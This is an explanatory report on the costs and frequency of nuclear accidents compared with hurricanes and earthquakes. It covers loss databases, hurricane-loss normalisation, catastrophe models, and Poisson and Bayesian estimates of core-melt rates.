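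The rules cover very different kinds of loss. The third most expensive event, at $15.5 billion, was a 1995 leak of sodium coolant at Monju, an experimental reactor in Tsuruga, Japan. The leak released no radioactivity and killed nobody, so most of the sum must be the cost of an expensive plant standing idle. *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents* (Hofert and Wüthrich, 2013) describes other entries from Sovacool's list, including a maintenance worker's fall through an unmarked manhole and shutdowns over earthquake concerns.

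Hofert and Wüthrich, who used the 102-event version, also found the reporting uneven. More than half of the losses below $20 million came from the United States, and every Asian event came from India or Japan, although other Asian countries also had reactors. American reports became more frequent after Three Mile Island, perhaps because people were paying more attention. Hofert and Wüthrich thought reporting below $20 million seemed rather arbitrary, so they kept only the 61 losses above that amount.

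Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used the same threshold. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), they acknowledge that many small events never appear on any public list. French operators alone report about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety. Most of these would cost too little to matter here. The ten most expensive events account for about 94% of the damage in the 2016 database, so the accuracy of the total depends mainly on the largest entries. Missing small events would distort the number of accidents much more than their total cost.

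### How much the largest entries have changed

These entries have changed a great deal in a few years:

| Accident | Earlier entry | Later entry | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | $28 billion (Hofert and Wüthrich, 2010 dollars) | $166 billion (Wheatley and colleagues, 2013 dollars) | 6 times |
| Chernobyl | $32 billion (2015 preprint) | $259 billion (2016) | 8 times |
| Three Mile Island | $2.8 billion (2015 preprint) | $11 billion (2016) | 4 times |

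The change for Fukushima is the easiest to understand. Hofert and Wüthrich, writing soon after the accident, described $28 billion as a first estimate. The later figure comes from Wheatley and colleagues, who converted an estimate of $150 billion from 2010 to 2013 dollars and added an amount for deaths. American inflation explains about $10 billion of the increase from $150 billion, and the deaths explain most of the rest. The result was well above the Japanese government's estimate at the time, about $100 billion, and somewhat below the $188 billion the government announced later in 2016.

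The Chernobyl and Three Mile Island figures rose within about a year of the preprint, long after the accidents. Hakner (2016) lists the new amounts in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, the University of Sussex's announcement of the published research, but does not explain the increases. The earlier figure for Three Mile Island, $2.8 billion, looks too low to cover both the reactor and its clean-up, which come to roughly $4 billion. The later figure, $11 billion, must include much more, perhaps replacement electricity.

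The database's largest entry, $259 billion for Chernobyl, may be the sum of Belarus's estimate of its own losses and an allowance for deaths. Belarus's estimate was $235 billion. The Chernobyl Forum expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation, and at $6 million each, these come to $24 billion. The total is exactly $259 billion, though this may be a coincidence. If the entry was calculated this way, it omits the economic losses of Ukraine, where the accident happened.

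In the 2015 preprint, Fukushima cost five times as much as Chernobyl, but in the 2016 paper Chernobyl cost one and a half times as much as Fukushima. The revision also nearly doubled the total damage from all accidents, from about $280 billion to about $500 billion. These totals are inferred from the largest accidents' shares of all damage, which were almost 60% for Fukushima in the preprint and 84% for Chernobyl and Fukushima together in the 2016 paper. The researchers had added 42 events, but the number costing more than $20 million had hardly changed, from about 100 to 104, so the $227 billion increase for Chernobyl accounts for practically the whole rise.

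Some of the published risk estimates stayed the same after the data were revised. In the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues used their lowest assumptions to calculate a 1% chance that nuclear accidents would cause more than $54.3 billion of damage in a year, which they described as almost double the damage from Chernobyl. The 2016 paper gives the same $54.3 billion but describes it as almost five times the damage from Three Mile Island. That amount is about a fifth of the revised figure for Chernobyl.

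## How much do hurricanes and other natural disasters cost?

In 2025 prices, natural disasters cost the world $220 billion in 2025 and $327 billion in 2024, compared with a ten-year average of $267 billion, according to Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026). Estimates of the average yearly cost of US hurricanes run from about $20 billion to $65 billion in 2024 dollars. The low figure comes from recorded storms since 1900 and the high one from simulated storms striking today's coast.

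### Who keeps the records, and what they count

The research institute of Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), publishes a loss record called sigma. Its 2025 list includes 190 natural disasters. To qualify, a disaster had to cause at least $68.1 million in insured losses or $136.3 million in economic losses, leave at least 20 people dead or missing, injure at least 50, or make at least 2,000 homeless.

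Economic loss in sigma means damage to buildings, infrastructure, vehicles and the like, plus the business that firms lose because of that damage. It excludes the lost earnings of suppliers elsewhere and any wider fall in national output. Belarus's estimate for Chernobyl included lost production, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing. Swiss Re Institute also warns that total losses indicate only the order of magnitude and are not directly comparable between events, because estimation methods vary widely.

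Munich Re, another reinsurer, has a database that goes back to 1980 and draws on government agencies, scientific institutes, insurers and the news media. RTÉ (2026) reported its totals as $224 billion for 2025 and $368 billion for 2024. The 2025 total is within 2% of Swiss Re's, but the 2024 total is about an eighth higher.

A single event can account for most of the difference between two loss estimates. For the first half of 2026, Munich Re's *Lower losses, growing risks* (2026) puts worldwide losses at nearly $112 billion, while Swiss Re Institute's *First-half 2026 insured natural catastrophe losses* (2026) puts them at $100 billion. The costliest disaster in both was a pair of earthquakes that struck Venezuela within minutes of each other on 24 June and killed more than 5,000 people. Munich Re expected the earthquakes to cost about $30 billion, while Swiss Re used an assessment that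 put damage to buildings and infrastructure at about $20 billion. This accounts for $10 billion of the $12 billion difference.

The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters in Belgium keeps the third worldwide record, EM-DAT. EM-DAT includes an event if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or an appeal for international help. It sets no minimum financial loss, so it includes many disasters in poor countries that an insurer's list might miss, but often without a damage figure. *Economic Losses, Poverty & Disasters* (2018), a report by the centre and the UN's disaster reduction office, found loss figures for 53% of the disasters in high-income countries between 1998 and 2017, but for only 13% of those in low-income countries.

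Insurance claims can't fill this gap, because 80–90% of losses in emerging economies are uninsured. When a magnitude 7.7 earthquake hit Myanmar in March 2025, it did an estimated $11 billion of damage there, but insurers received claims for only a little over $200 million, so analysts had to estimate the other 98% without them. Africa accounts for just 1% of the economic losses Swiss Re counted for 2025. Cheaper property must explain part of this, but some of the damage probably went unrecorded. The world totals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

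The United States has a much better record of disaster losses. The federal National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) used to list every weather disaster that had caused at least $1 billion in direct losses, adjusted for inflation. The Trump administration discontinued the list in May 2025, according to E&E News' *Billion-dollar disasters hit near-record in 2025* (2026). Climate Central (2025), a science nonprofit, then took it over with the same methods and the same lead scientist, Adam Smith.

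As of March 2026, Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* (2026) listed 431 events since 1980, with a total cost of more than $3.1 trillion in 2026 dollars. The list excludes earthquakes, because they aren't weather, and disasters that cost less than $1 billion. Climate Central's *2025 in review* (2026) records 23 events in 2025, which together cost $115 billion. That was the third-highest number of events in any year, but not the third-highest cost, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost far more in 2005.

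### A year without a hurricane

No hurricane came ashore on the US mainland in 2025, which had not happened for ten years. Three Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5, the top of the scale for wind speed, and only one season on record has had more. But the prevailing winds steered the most intense storms away from the American mainland. One of them, Melissa, hit Jamaica with sustained winds of about 185 miles per hour and caused around $8.8 billion in losses, making it the country's costliest disaster.

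Insurers worldwide paid $107 billion for natural disasters in 2025. The long-term trend implied $140 billion, and Swiss Re Institute attributes the shortfall to luck rather than to any fall in the risk. An estimate based on 2025 alone would suggest that hurricanes cost the United States almost nothing. An estimate based on 2005, the year of Katrina, would be too high, because insured losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and European winter storms were 575% above their trend that year.

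The 2026 season was quiet too, this time because of a very strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic storms. The Atlantic produced one hurricane instead of the usual seven, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that the hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. Two cheap years in a row are not unusual. No major hurricane struck the United States between 2006 and 2016, and then Harvey, Irma and Maria all struck in 2017.

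### The costliest storms and earthquakes

The hurricane figures below come from the billion-dollar disaster list as it stood when NOAA still ran it. The earthquake figures are Munich Re's estimates, converted here to 2024 dollars using US consumer prices.

| Event | Cost at the time ($ billion) | In 2024 dollars ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami, Japan, 2011 | 210 | about 290 |
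| Kobe earthquake, Japan, 1995 | 100 | about 205 |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 125 | 201 |
| Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | 125 | 160 |
| Sichuan earthquake, China, 2008 | 85 | about 125 |
| Hurricane Ian, 2022 | 113 | 120 |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 90 | 115 |
| Northridge earthquake, California, 1994 | 44 | about 95 |
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | 65 | 89 |

The Tōhoku earthquake set off the Fukushima accident. Munich Re's $210 billion figure covers the earthquake and tsunami but not the nuclear accident, so the two losses can be compared without double counting.

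Hurricanes and tropical storms caused about $1.5 trillion of the damage on the American list between 1980 and 2024, an average of $34 billion a year in 2024 dollars. Katrina caused 13% of the total, and without it the average would be about $30 billion. Hurricane losses also have a heavy tail, but the nuclear average depends far more on its largest events.

### What would an old hurricane cost today?

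Correcting the $34 billion average for inflation doesn't account for growth in coastal housing. A storm in 1985 hit fewer houses than the same storm would now. Analysts can adjust for this by normalising the older storms, which means estimating what each would cost if it struck today. The *Reactor Safety Study* left older storms out instead.

The standard method multiplies the original loss by three factors. The hurricane that hit Miami in September 1926 did about $105 million of damage. With rounded factors, the calculation for 2018 goes like this:

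1. Prices had risen between eleven and twelve times, which brings the loss to about $1.2 billion.
2. Wealth per person had grown about fivefold on top of inflation, so each resident had more to lose. The loss is now about $6 billion.
3. The population of the counties in the storm's path had grown about fortyfold, which brings the loss to roughly $240 billion.

*Normalized hurricane damage in the continental United States 1900–2017* (Weinkle, Landsea, Collins and colleagues, 2018) puts the normalised damage from the 1926 Miami hurricane at $236 billion, twice its figure for Katrina and the highest of any hurricane in American history. Adjusted only for inflation, the damage would barely exceed $1 billion.

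Because the factors are multiplied, an error in any of them causes a proportional error in the result. The method also assumes that damage grows in proportion to people and wealth. This assumption overstates the loss where newer buildings are stronger than older ones, as many in Florida are since the state tightened its building code after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and understates it where new residents have settled mainly on the beachfront. Some analysts count houses instead of people to account for shrinking households. For the Miami storm, the choice makes a fairly small difference. *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States* (Pielke, Gratz, Landsea and colleagues, 2008) estimated the loss at $157 billion using population and $140 billion using housing, both in 2005 dollars.

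Weinkle and colleagues counted 197 hurricanes between 1900 and 2017, with total normalised damage of about $2 trillion. The average is just under $17 billion a year in 2018 dollars, or about $21 billion in 2024 dollars. This is lower than the $34 billion from the billion-dollar list, even though normalising raises the damage figures for old storms. One reason is that the study covers only the continental United States, so it leaves out Maria's destruction in Puerto Rico. It also includes long stretches with fewer bad storms than the years since 2004.

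But the biggest reason may be that the two sources start from different loss estimates. Weinkle and colleagues put Harvey's losses at $62 billion, while NOAA's list puts them at $125 billion. Harvey was too recent for normalising to have changed the figure much. Even for a storm that American officials and insurers studied closely, serious estimates can differ by a factor of two.

### Are hurricanes becoming more destructive?

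Hurricane losses in the United States have risen steeply since 1900. Researchers agree that growth in population and property explains most of the rise, but they disagree about whether losses have still risen after adjusting for that growth. If hurricanes have become more destructive, average losses over the past century will be too low an estimate for the next decade.

A 2008 paper by Pielke and colleagues found no clear trend in normalised hurricane losses, and a 2018 paper by Weinkle and colleagues, including Pielke, found no significant one. They point out that the number and strength of hurricanes reaching the American coast haven't shown a significant trend since 1900 either. The lack of a trend in adjusted losses is what we would expect if the storms have not changed and the normalisation is right.

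Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Christensen (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Normalized US hurricane damage estimates using area of total destruction, 1900–2018*. They divided each storm's damage by the value of property per square kilometre around its landfall, which gives the area the storm would have had to destroy completely to do that much damage. For example, $10 billion of damage on a coast with $50 million of property per square kilometre is equivalent to the total destruction of 200 square kilometres. On a coast with ten times that value of property per square kilometre, the same loss is equivalent to only 20 square kilometres, so the second storm was probably much weaker or only grazed the expensive part.

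Measured this way, hurricane damage has trended upward, which Grinsted and his co-authors attribute to global warming. The most damaging storms became more frequent at a rate of 330% per century. They argue that their measure is less noisy than the conventional one, which would make a trend easier to detect.

Pielke has objected that their loss data join two sources, and that the source for recent decades counts more kinds of cost than the earlier one. This would make losses appear to rise even if the storms had stayed the same. The objection is serious, because the two figures for Harvey show that the choice of source can make this much difference. But the finding of no significant trend is weaker evidence than it sounds, because losses are so uneven that a real increase could easily go unnoticed. The 1926 storm alone makes up about 12% of all normalised damage in 118 years. Stronger buildings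 could also be hiding an increase, because the conventional method doesn't adjust for them.

The dispute looks unresolved. It matters for a comparison with nuclear accidents mainly because, if Grinsted and his co-authors are right, the historical averages understate what hurricanes now cost.

### Simulating storms that haven't happened

Insurers used to set hurricane premiums largely from past claims. They now rely on catastrophe models, which are computer simulations of disasters and the damage they do. A hurricane model works in roughly four stages.

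Modellers first use the historical record to estimate how many hurricanes form in a year, where they come ashore, how strong and large they are, and how fast they move. A computer then draws storms at random from these distributions, one simulated year after another. For each storm, it calculates the wind and flooding at every location in the path and estimates the damage to each building there from its materials, age, roof and height. Finally, it applies the terms of the insurance policies to work out how much of the damage insurers would pay.

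The *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) from Verisk, one of the main companies that sell catastrophe models, describes 100,000-year simulations of storms, earthquakes, floods and wildfires in more than 120 countries and regions. Each simulated year is a possible version of the coming year, with today's buildings and roughly today's climate. The average loss across all the years is the expected annual loss. The modellers rank the years by loss to get the exceedance curve, so the 1,000th worst year has a return period of 100 years.

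Verisk estimates that natural disasters cause an average of $171 billion in insured losses worldwide each year. A 1-in-20 year would cost insurers $309 billion, a 1-in-100 year $477 billion, and a 1-in-250 year $606 billion. Even the 1-in-250 loss is only about three and a half times the annual average.

Verisk estimates that economic losses average $450 billion. It scaled this figure up from its $171 billion average for insured losses rather than simulating it directly, having estimated from past disasters that insurers cover about 38% of economic losses. Swiss Re Institute's ten-year figures imply that insurers covered 42%, which would lower the total to about $410 billion. Both totals are well above the recorded average of $267 billion.

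The US Congressional Budget Office also used simulated storms in *Expected Costs of Damage From Hurricane Winds and Storm-Related Flooding* (2019), which put expected hurricane damage in the United States at $54 billion a year, or roughly $65 billion in 2024 dollars. That is nearly twice the average from the billion-dollar list, partly because the simulated storms all strike today's coast, while many of the recorded ones struck in the 1980s and 1990s, when the coast was less built up.

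A model can also include disasters that are plausible but missing from the record, such as a Category 5 hurricane passing directly over Miami. It can allow for the rise in prices after a disaster, when thousands of owners want builders at once. Verisk estimates that the price rise adds 13% to average hurricane losses in the United States, and 23% to the loss from a storm with a 100-year return period.

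A simulation doesn't add new evidence. If modellers have the frequency of major hurricanes wrong by a third, results from 100,000 simulated years will be precise but still contain that error. The accident model in the *Reactor Safety Study* had the same limitation, but modellers can check a hurricane model against far more history, because hurricanes made landfall in the continental United States 206 times between 1900 and 2017.

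### How well do the models do?

Modellers can test each stage of a hurricane model separately. They compare the simulated number of landfalls along each stretch of coast with the historical number, the calculated winds with measurements from past storms, and the predicted damage with insurance claims. In Florida, a state commission of outside experts has to approve a model before insurers can use it to justify the rates they charge homeowners.

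The most famous test of catastrophe models was Hurricane Andrew in 1992. According to Michael Lewis's *In Nature's Casino* (2007), Karen Clark, founder of one of the first modelling companies, told insurers within hours of landfall that the storm might cost them $13 billion. Many in the industry thought the figure absurd. The claims came to $15.5 billion, and eleven insurers failed. The models did worse with Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when much of the damage came from the collapse of the levees protecting New Orleans, a risk the models had not represented well.

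Modellers can disagree widely about losses even after a storm, when they know its track and strength, as they did recently with Hurricane Isaias. Clark's present company, Karen Clark & Co., expected about $3 billion of privately insured losses from wind and storm surge (Rabb, 2026, *KCC Says Isaias Insured Losses to Be $3 Billion*). Moody's expected insurers to lose between $2.5 billion and $4.5 billion (Evans, 2026, *Moody's estimates insured losses from hurricane Isaias in $2.5bn to $4.5bn range*). Two days later, *Isaias spared Gulf energy infrastructure as modelers' loss estimates settle* (Recamara, 2026) gave the modellers' range as $1 billion to $3 billion. The highest figure is four and a half times the lowest, though the estimates may not all cover the same kinds of policy.

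An average over many storms should be more reliable than an estimate for one, as long as the errors don't all go in the same direction. Verisk's comparison with actual losses suggests that its average is at least roughly right. Insured losses over the past ten years averaged $134 billion a year after adjustment for inflation and growth in property, and the modelled average of $171 billion is 28% higher. The modelled figure could well be correct, since ten years are unlikely to include a disaster as large as a great earthquake under Tokyo. It could also be too high, and another decade of data probably wouldn't be enough to tell which. Verisk also notes that the fires and thunderstorms of 2025 fell within its modelled range, but this is a weak test, because a range wide enough for 100,000 simulated years will include almost anything that happens.

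Verisk's modelled average has roughly doubled since 2021, when it was $87 billion. The value of property in the countries it covers grew by about 7% a year, which alone would have raised the average to around $120 billion. Most of the remaining $50 billion must come from changes to the models, including new regions and hazards, revised hurricane models and a new treatment of rising repair costs.

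## How often do serious nuclear accidents happen, judging by the record?

Three accidents at commercial nuclear power plants have wrecked a reactor core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. They happened over about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, which is a rate of 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, or one accident every 16 years for a fleet of today's size. With only three accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of this estimate to two and a half times it.

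*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, by the physicist Raju (2014), gives the IAEA's total of reactor-years as 15,247 at the end of 2012. According to GRS, a German organisation that researches reactor safety, 415 reactors are now operating. Another 14 years at that level would bring the total to about 21,000 by the end of 2026. Rounding this to 20,000 is accurate enough, because an error of 5% is small compared with the uncertainty about the accidents.

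### From a count to a rate

Suppose that every reactor has the same constant chance λ of a serious accident per reactor-year, and that one accident makes no difference to the chance of another. Over T reactor-years the expected number of accidents is λT, and the probability of exactly n accidents is

e^(−λT) × (λT)^n / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This is the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. The best estimate of λ is simply n/T.

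People sometimes confuse the expected number of accidents with the probability of having one. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) describes a 2011 French newspaper article whose two writers made this mistake. They divided four wrecked reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, and got 1.2. They concluded that an accident in Europe within 30 years was certain. But 1.2 is the expected number of accidents. Under a Poisson model, the probability of at least one is about 70%, or 46% if Fukushima's three reactors count as one accident.

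Statisticians use a 90% interval to show how far n/T might be from the true accident rate. Its upper limit is the rate at which there would have been only a 5% chance of n or fewer accidents, and its lower limit is the rate at which there would have been only a 5% chance of n or more.

If a hazard has occurred only once, its true rate could be 4.7 times higher than the rate estimated from that event, or 19 times lower. These limits come from a 5% chance of seeing one event or none when 4.7 are expected, and a 5% chance of seeing at least one when 0.05 are expected. The NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* gives the same two factors for the largest storm or earthquake on record. With five events, the factors shrink to 2.1 higher and 2.5 lower, and with 50 events, to 1.3 in both directions.

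For larger counts, the limits can be found from standard chi-square tables, because in a Poisson process twice the expected number of events up to the moment of the nth event follows a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. After n accidents, the lower limit on the expected number is half the 5th percentile of chi-square with 2n degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 95th percentile with 2n + 2. For three accidents, the limits are 0.82 and 7.75. Dividing them by 20,000 reactor-years gives the limits on the rate.

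| What the analyst counts | Number | Per 10,000 reactor-years | 90% interval | Return period, 415 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a large release | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 24 years |
| Accidents with severe core damage | 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 to 3.9 | 16 years |
| Severely damaged cores | 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 to 5.3 | 10 years |

The intervals account only for chance. They assume a constant rate and independent events, but the events in the last row are not all independent.

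### Three reactors and one tsunami

The three cores at Fukushima melted because of the same earthquake and tsunami. Raju notes that the site had 13 backup diesel generators. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had an independent one in ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion.

The tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about ten kilometres to the south. One of Daini's outside power lines survived, and the staff managed to prevent an accident (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*). With worse luck, the worldwide number of damaged cores might have gone from two to nine in a few days, and a Poisson calculation would have treated the seven new ones as independent events.

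Raju counts the Fukushima reactors separately because each also adds its own operating years to the total. This gives a fair estimate of the average rate of severe core damage, five cores in 20,000 reactor-years. But the interval in the table, 1.0 to 5.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, is too narrow because the record contains only three independent accidents. Counting three accidents with an average of 1.7 damaged cores each widens the interval to roughly 0.7 to 6.5, and even that ignores the uncertainty about how many cores the next accident would damage.

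The number of accidents is a better basis for estimating expected damage than the number of damaged cores. Japan's cost estimates for Fukushima cover all three reactors, so multiplying them by the frequency of damaged cores would count the cost of the same evacuation three times.

### Which accidents belong on the list?

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a core melt. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four at power reactors: the three well-known accidents and one at Chapelcross in Scotland in 1967. Raju leaves out Chapelcross but includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque include all of these and add three accidents at experimental and demonstration reactors in the United States, for a total of ten. Bizet and Lévêque, in *Assessing the risks of nuclear accidents*,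 count 12, which matches that total if Fukushima is counted three times.

| Source | Core melts | Reactor-years | Per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 2.7 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 15,247 | 3.9 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted three times | 8 | 15,247 | 5.2 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | 14,500 | 6.9 |
| Bizet and Lévêque | 12 | 14,500 | 8.3 |

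The highest rate is three times the lowest. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues count only five core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They call it misleading to include experimental reactors, which are small, or weapons facilities, which had a different purpose and different oversight. They treat the small melts as near misses. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, 50 kilograms of the more than 100 tonnes of fuel melted. At Greifswald, they say, some fuel overheated but none melted.

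The narrow list seems right for comparing damage, because a melt of less than 1% of a core doesn't lead to an evacuation. The longer lists are more useful for estimating how often cooling fails. Raju also counts Three Mile Island as a large release, which is hard to defend because so little radioactivity escaped.

All the studies in the table used data that ended in 2011 or 2012. Analysts tend to count just after an accident, when the rate looks highest. At the end of 2012, the record showed three accidents, or 2.0 per 10,000 reactor-years. The rate has since fallen to 1.5 because reactors have kept running without another such accident.

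Another approach uses the IAEA's severity scale, which runs from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are at level 7 and Three Mile Island is at level 5. Ha-Duong and Journé's *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) calculates from the historical record that five randomly chosen years have a 14% chance of containing a level 7 accident and a 67% chance of containing one at level 4 or above. The first figure corresponds to one such accident in about 33 years. This rate is lower than the once in 24 years in the first table partly because it gives every calendar year equal weight, including those in the 1950s and 1960s, when the world had few reactors. The second figure depends heavily on how analysts decide which accidents reach level 4, and the paper warns that the definition of an accident is fuzzy.

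### What a clean record can show

By 1975, American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. If the expected number of events is 3, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. So after T reactor-years without an accident, an analyst can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 3/T per reactor-year, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

For American reactors in 1975, the upper limit was 3/200, or one core melt in 67 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* put the probability at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, about 300 times lower, so the record without a melt was too short to test that estimate. Confirming one in 20,000 from experience alone would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or about 145 years with today's fleet. Confirming one in a million would take more than 7,000 years.

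National records prove even less. France had 1,874 reactor-years without a large release by the end of 2012, which shows only that its rate was probably below one per 625 reactor-years, a limit 16 times the world's average rate of large releases. India had about 357 reactor-years by the end of 2011, enough to rule out rates above one per 119 reactor-years. Raju reports that a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission had put the chance of an accident there at "1-in-infinity".

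### Testing the estimate of one in 20,000

If the 1975 estimate had been right for every reactor in the world, 20,000 reactor-years should have produced about one core melt accident. The chance of three or more would then be 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + ½), or about 8%, so a statistician using the usual 5% threshold would not reject the estimate. Counting five separate cores would lower the figure to 0.4%, but that calculation assumes the meltdowns were independent, and a single tsunami caused three of them.

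The study's estimate had a margin of error of a factor of five. At the top of that range, one in 4,000, the expected number of accidents is five, so three would not be surprising. The record therefore suggests that the central estimate was too low, perhaps by a factor of three, but it doesn't show that the range was wrong.

The test is also slightly unfair, because the study covered only the two types of water-cooled reactor then in commercial use in the United States, and Chernobyl had a graphite reactor of a different type. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents and fewer reactor-years. Assuming the two types account for roughly four-fifths of total reactor-years, the estimate implies 0.8 accidents and a 19% chance of two or more. For the United States alone, which has had one accident in about 5,200 reactor-years, it implies a 23% chance of at least one. The 1975 estimate looks reasonable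 on this narrower test. But an estimate of the expected damage from the world's reactors has to include Chernobyl, because people were running reactors of that type.

Later assessments can be tested in the same way. According to Sornette and colleagues, engineers put the core damage frequency of most existing plants between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. At one in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is about a third. At one in 100,000, it is 0.1%, or about 1% excluding Chernobyl and the other unusual designs. The record is therefore strong evidence against an average of one in 100,000 but consistent with one in 10,000, which is also the international guideline's upper limit for an operating plant.

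Large releases fit the engineering estimates less well. Engineers usually estimate that they are ten times rarer than core damage, so even the cautious figure is one in 100,000 per reactor-year. That implies 0.2 large releases so far, but there have been two, and the chance of two or more is about 2%. The mismatch mostly disappears without Chernobyl, which leaves one release where 0.16 were expected. The chance of at least one is then 15%.

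### Have reactors become safer?

Few people in the industry believe the accident rate has stayed constant, though the assumption is convenient. The simplest check is to compare the record through Chernobyl with the record since. The first period had two accidents in roughly 3,800 reactor-years, a rate of about 5 per 10,000 reactor-years. The second has had one in 17,000 or so, a rate of 0.6 per 10,000. Even if the rate had never changed, there would be about a 9% chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in the first period. Dividing the record just after an accident also makes the early rate look as high as possible.

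Because there have been so few core melts, researchers have studied smaller accidents. Sornette and colleagues used Benjamin Sovacool's list of 99 events and found that the rate of costly nuclear incidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl. From the same list, Rose and Sweeting estimated that a reactor's yearly chance of an accident or incident fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010, while the industry's experience grew 150-fold. When they repeated the analysis with 16 events from a list in *The Guardian*, they found no sign of learning. Sixteen events are too few to reveal a moderate improvement, so this doesn't contradict their first result.

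The quality of the lists is a bigger worry. Sovacool's list has 54 accidents in the United States over 3,731 reactor-years, but Rose and Sweeting would have expected about 15 at the rate seen in other countries. They couldn't tell whether American reactors had more accidents or just reported more of them. If reporting has improved over the decades, as seems likely, accidents have fallen by more than the lists show. In Rose and Sweeting's figures, core melts are also only about 4 to 15 times rarer than other accidents, which again suggests that many small events are missing. Accidents may also cluster. Wheatley and colleagues found that a distribution with more year-to-year variation than the Poisson fitted their counts somewhat better, although they kept the Poisson for simplicity.

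Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted four models to the ten core melts on their list and compared them to see how much Fukushima changed the estimated frequency of core melts.

| Model | Rate before Fukushima (per 10,000) | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6.2 | 6.7 | up 8% |
| Constant rate combined with an engineering estimate | 4.1 | 4.4 | up 8% |
| Steady improvement over time | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 times |
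| Recent accidents count for more | 0.4 | 19.5 | 44 times |

In the third model, the estimated rate fell by about 11% a year. Part of this decline is probably due to which accidents were included, because the first three on the list happened at experimental and demonstration reactors, which the industry later stopped relying on. The decline would be slower for commercial plants alone.

The economists Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the last model. It reduces the weight of old evidence gradually, by about 19% a year, because the same plants stay in service for decades and improvements spread slowly. A statistical test favoured this over treating each year as independent. But an accident keeps less than 1% of its original weight after 25 years, so by 2010 Chernobyl had almost no effect on the estimate, and a single new accident then raised it 44-fold. (They describe the increase as tenfold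 in their abstract.) For 433 reactors, the new rate would mean nearly one core melt a year. They meant it as a forecast for the following year only, and the model lowers the rate after each year without an accident. Still, the reactors can't have become 44 times more dangerous in a year, and an estimate that changes so much after one event is a poor basis for calculating average damage.

### Combining the record with engineers' estimates

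Bizet and Lévêque reject estimating the probability of an accident from accident counts alone, because this ignores fifty years of engineering knowledge and treats very different reactors as identical. They also reject relying only on engineers' assessments, which leave out the accidents that engineers failed to foresee. In a later presentation, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (2016), they take an annual probability of one in 10,000 per reactor as typical of past events and one in a million as typical of assessments. For 400 reactors, the first figure implies a major accident every 25 years and the second implies one every 2,500 years.

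Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine them. The analyst begins with a "prior", a statement of what seemed likely before looking at the accidents, and updates it with the record. For Poisson events the arithmetic is easy if the analyst expresses the prior as imaginary experience: a accidents in b reactor-years. Adding the real record of n accidents in T reactor-years gives an updated rate of

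(a + n) / (b + T)

In 1990 the NRC published assessments of five American plants, with an average estimated core damage frequency of about 0.9 per 10,000 reactor-years. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque treated this as one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Adding the ten accidents they counted in about 15,000 reactor-years gives 11 in 25,000, or 4.4 per 10,000, the figure in the second row of the table above.

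The same method works for the narrower count. If the 1975 estimate is treated as one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, adding the three real accidents in another 20,000 gives four in 40,000, or 1.0 per 10,000. A sceptic might give the estimate only a tenth of that weight, or 0.1 accidents in 2,000 reactor-years, which raises the rate to 1.4, just below the 1.5 from the record alone. No formula determines how many reactor-years an engineering study should count for, but the result stays within the 90% interval for reasonable choices.

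Raju instead uses Bayesian methods to calculate how likely it is that the true rate is as low as manufacturers say. He starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then updates on the accidents. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR reactor at about 0.7 in a million per reactor-year. Even counting Fukushima as a single accident, Raju finds a probability of 3 in a billion billion that the true rate is this low. The probability rises to one in 100 billion when he allows for safety improving with experience. He concludes that probabilistic safety assessment is seriously flawed.

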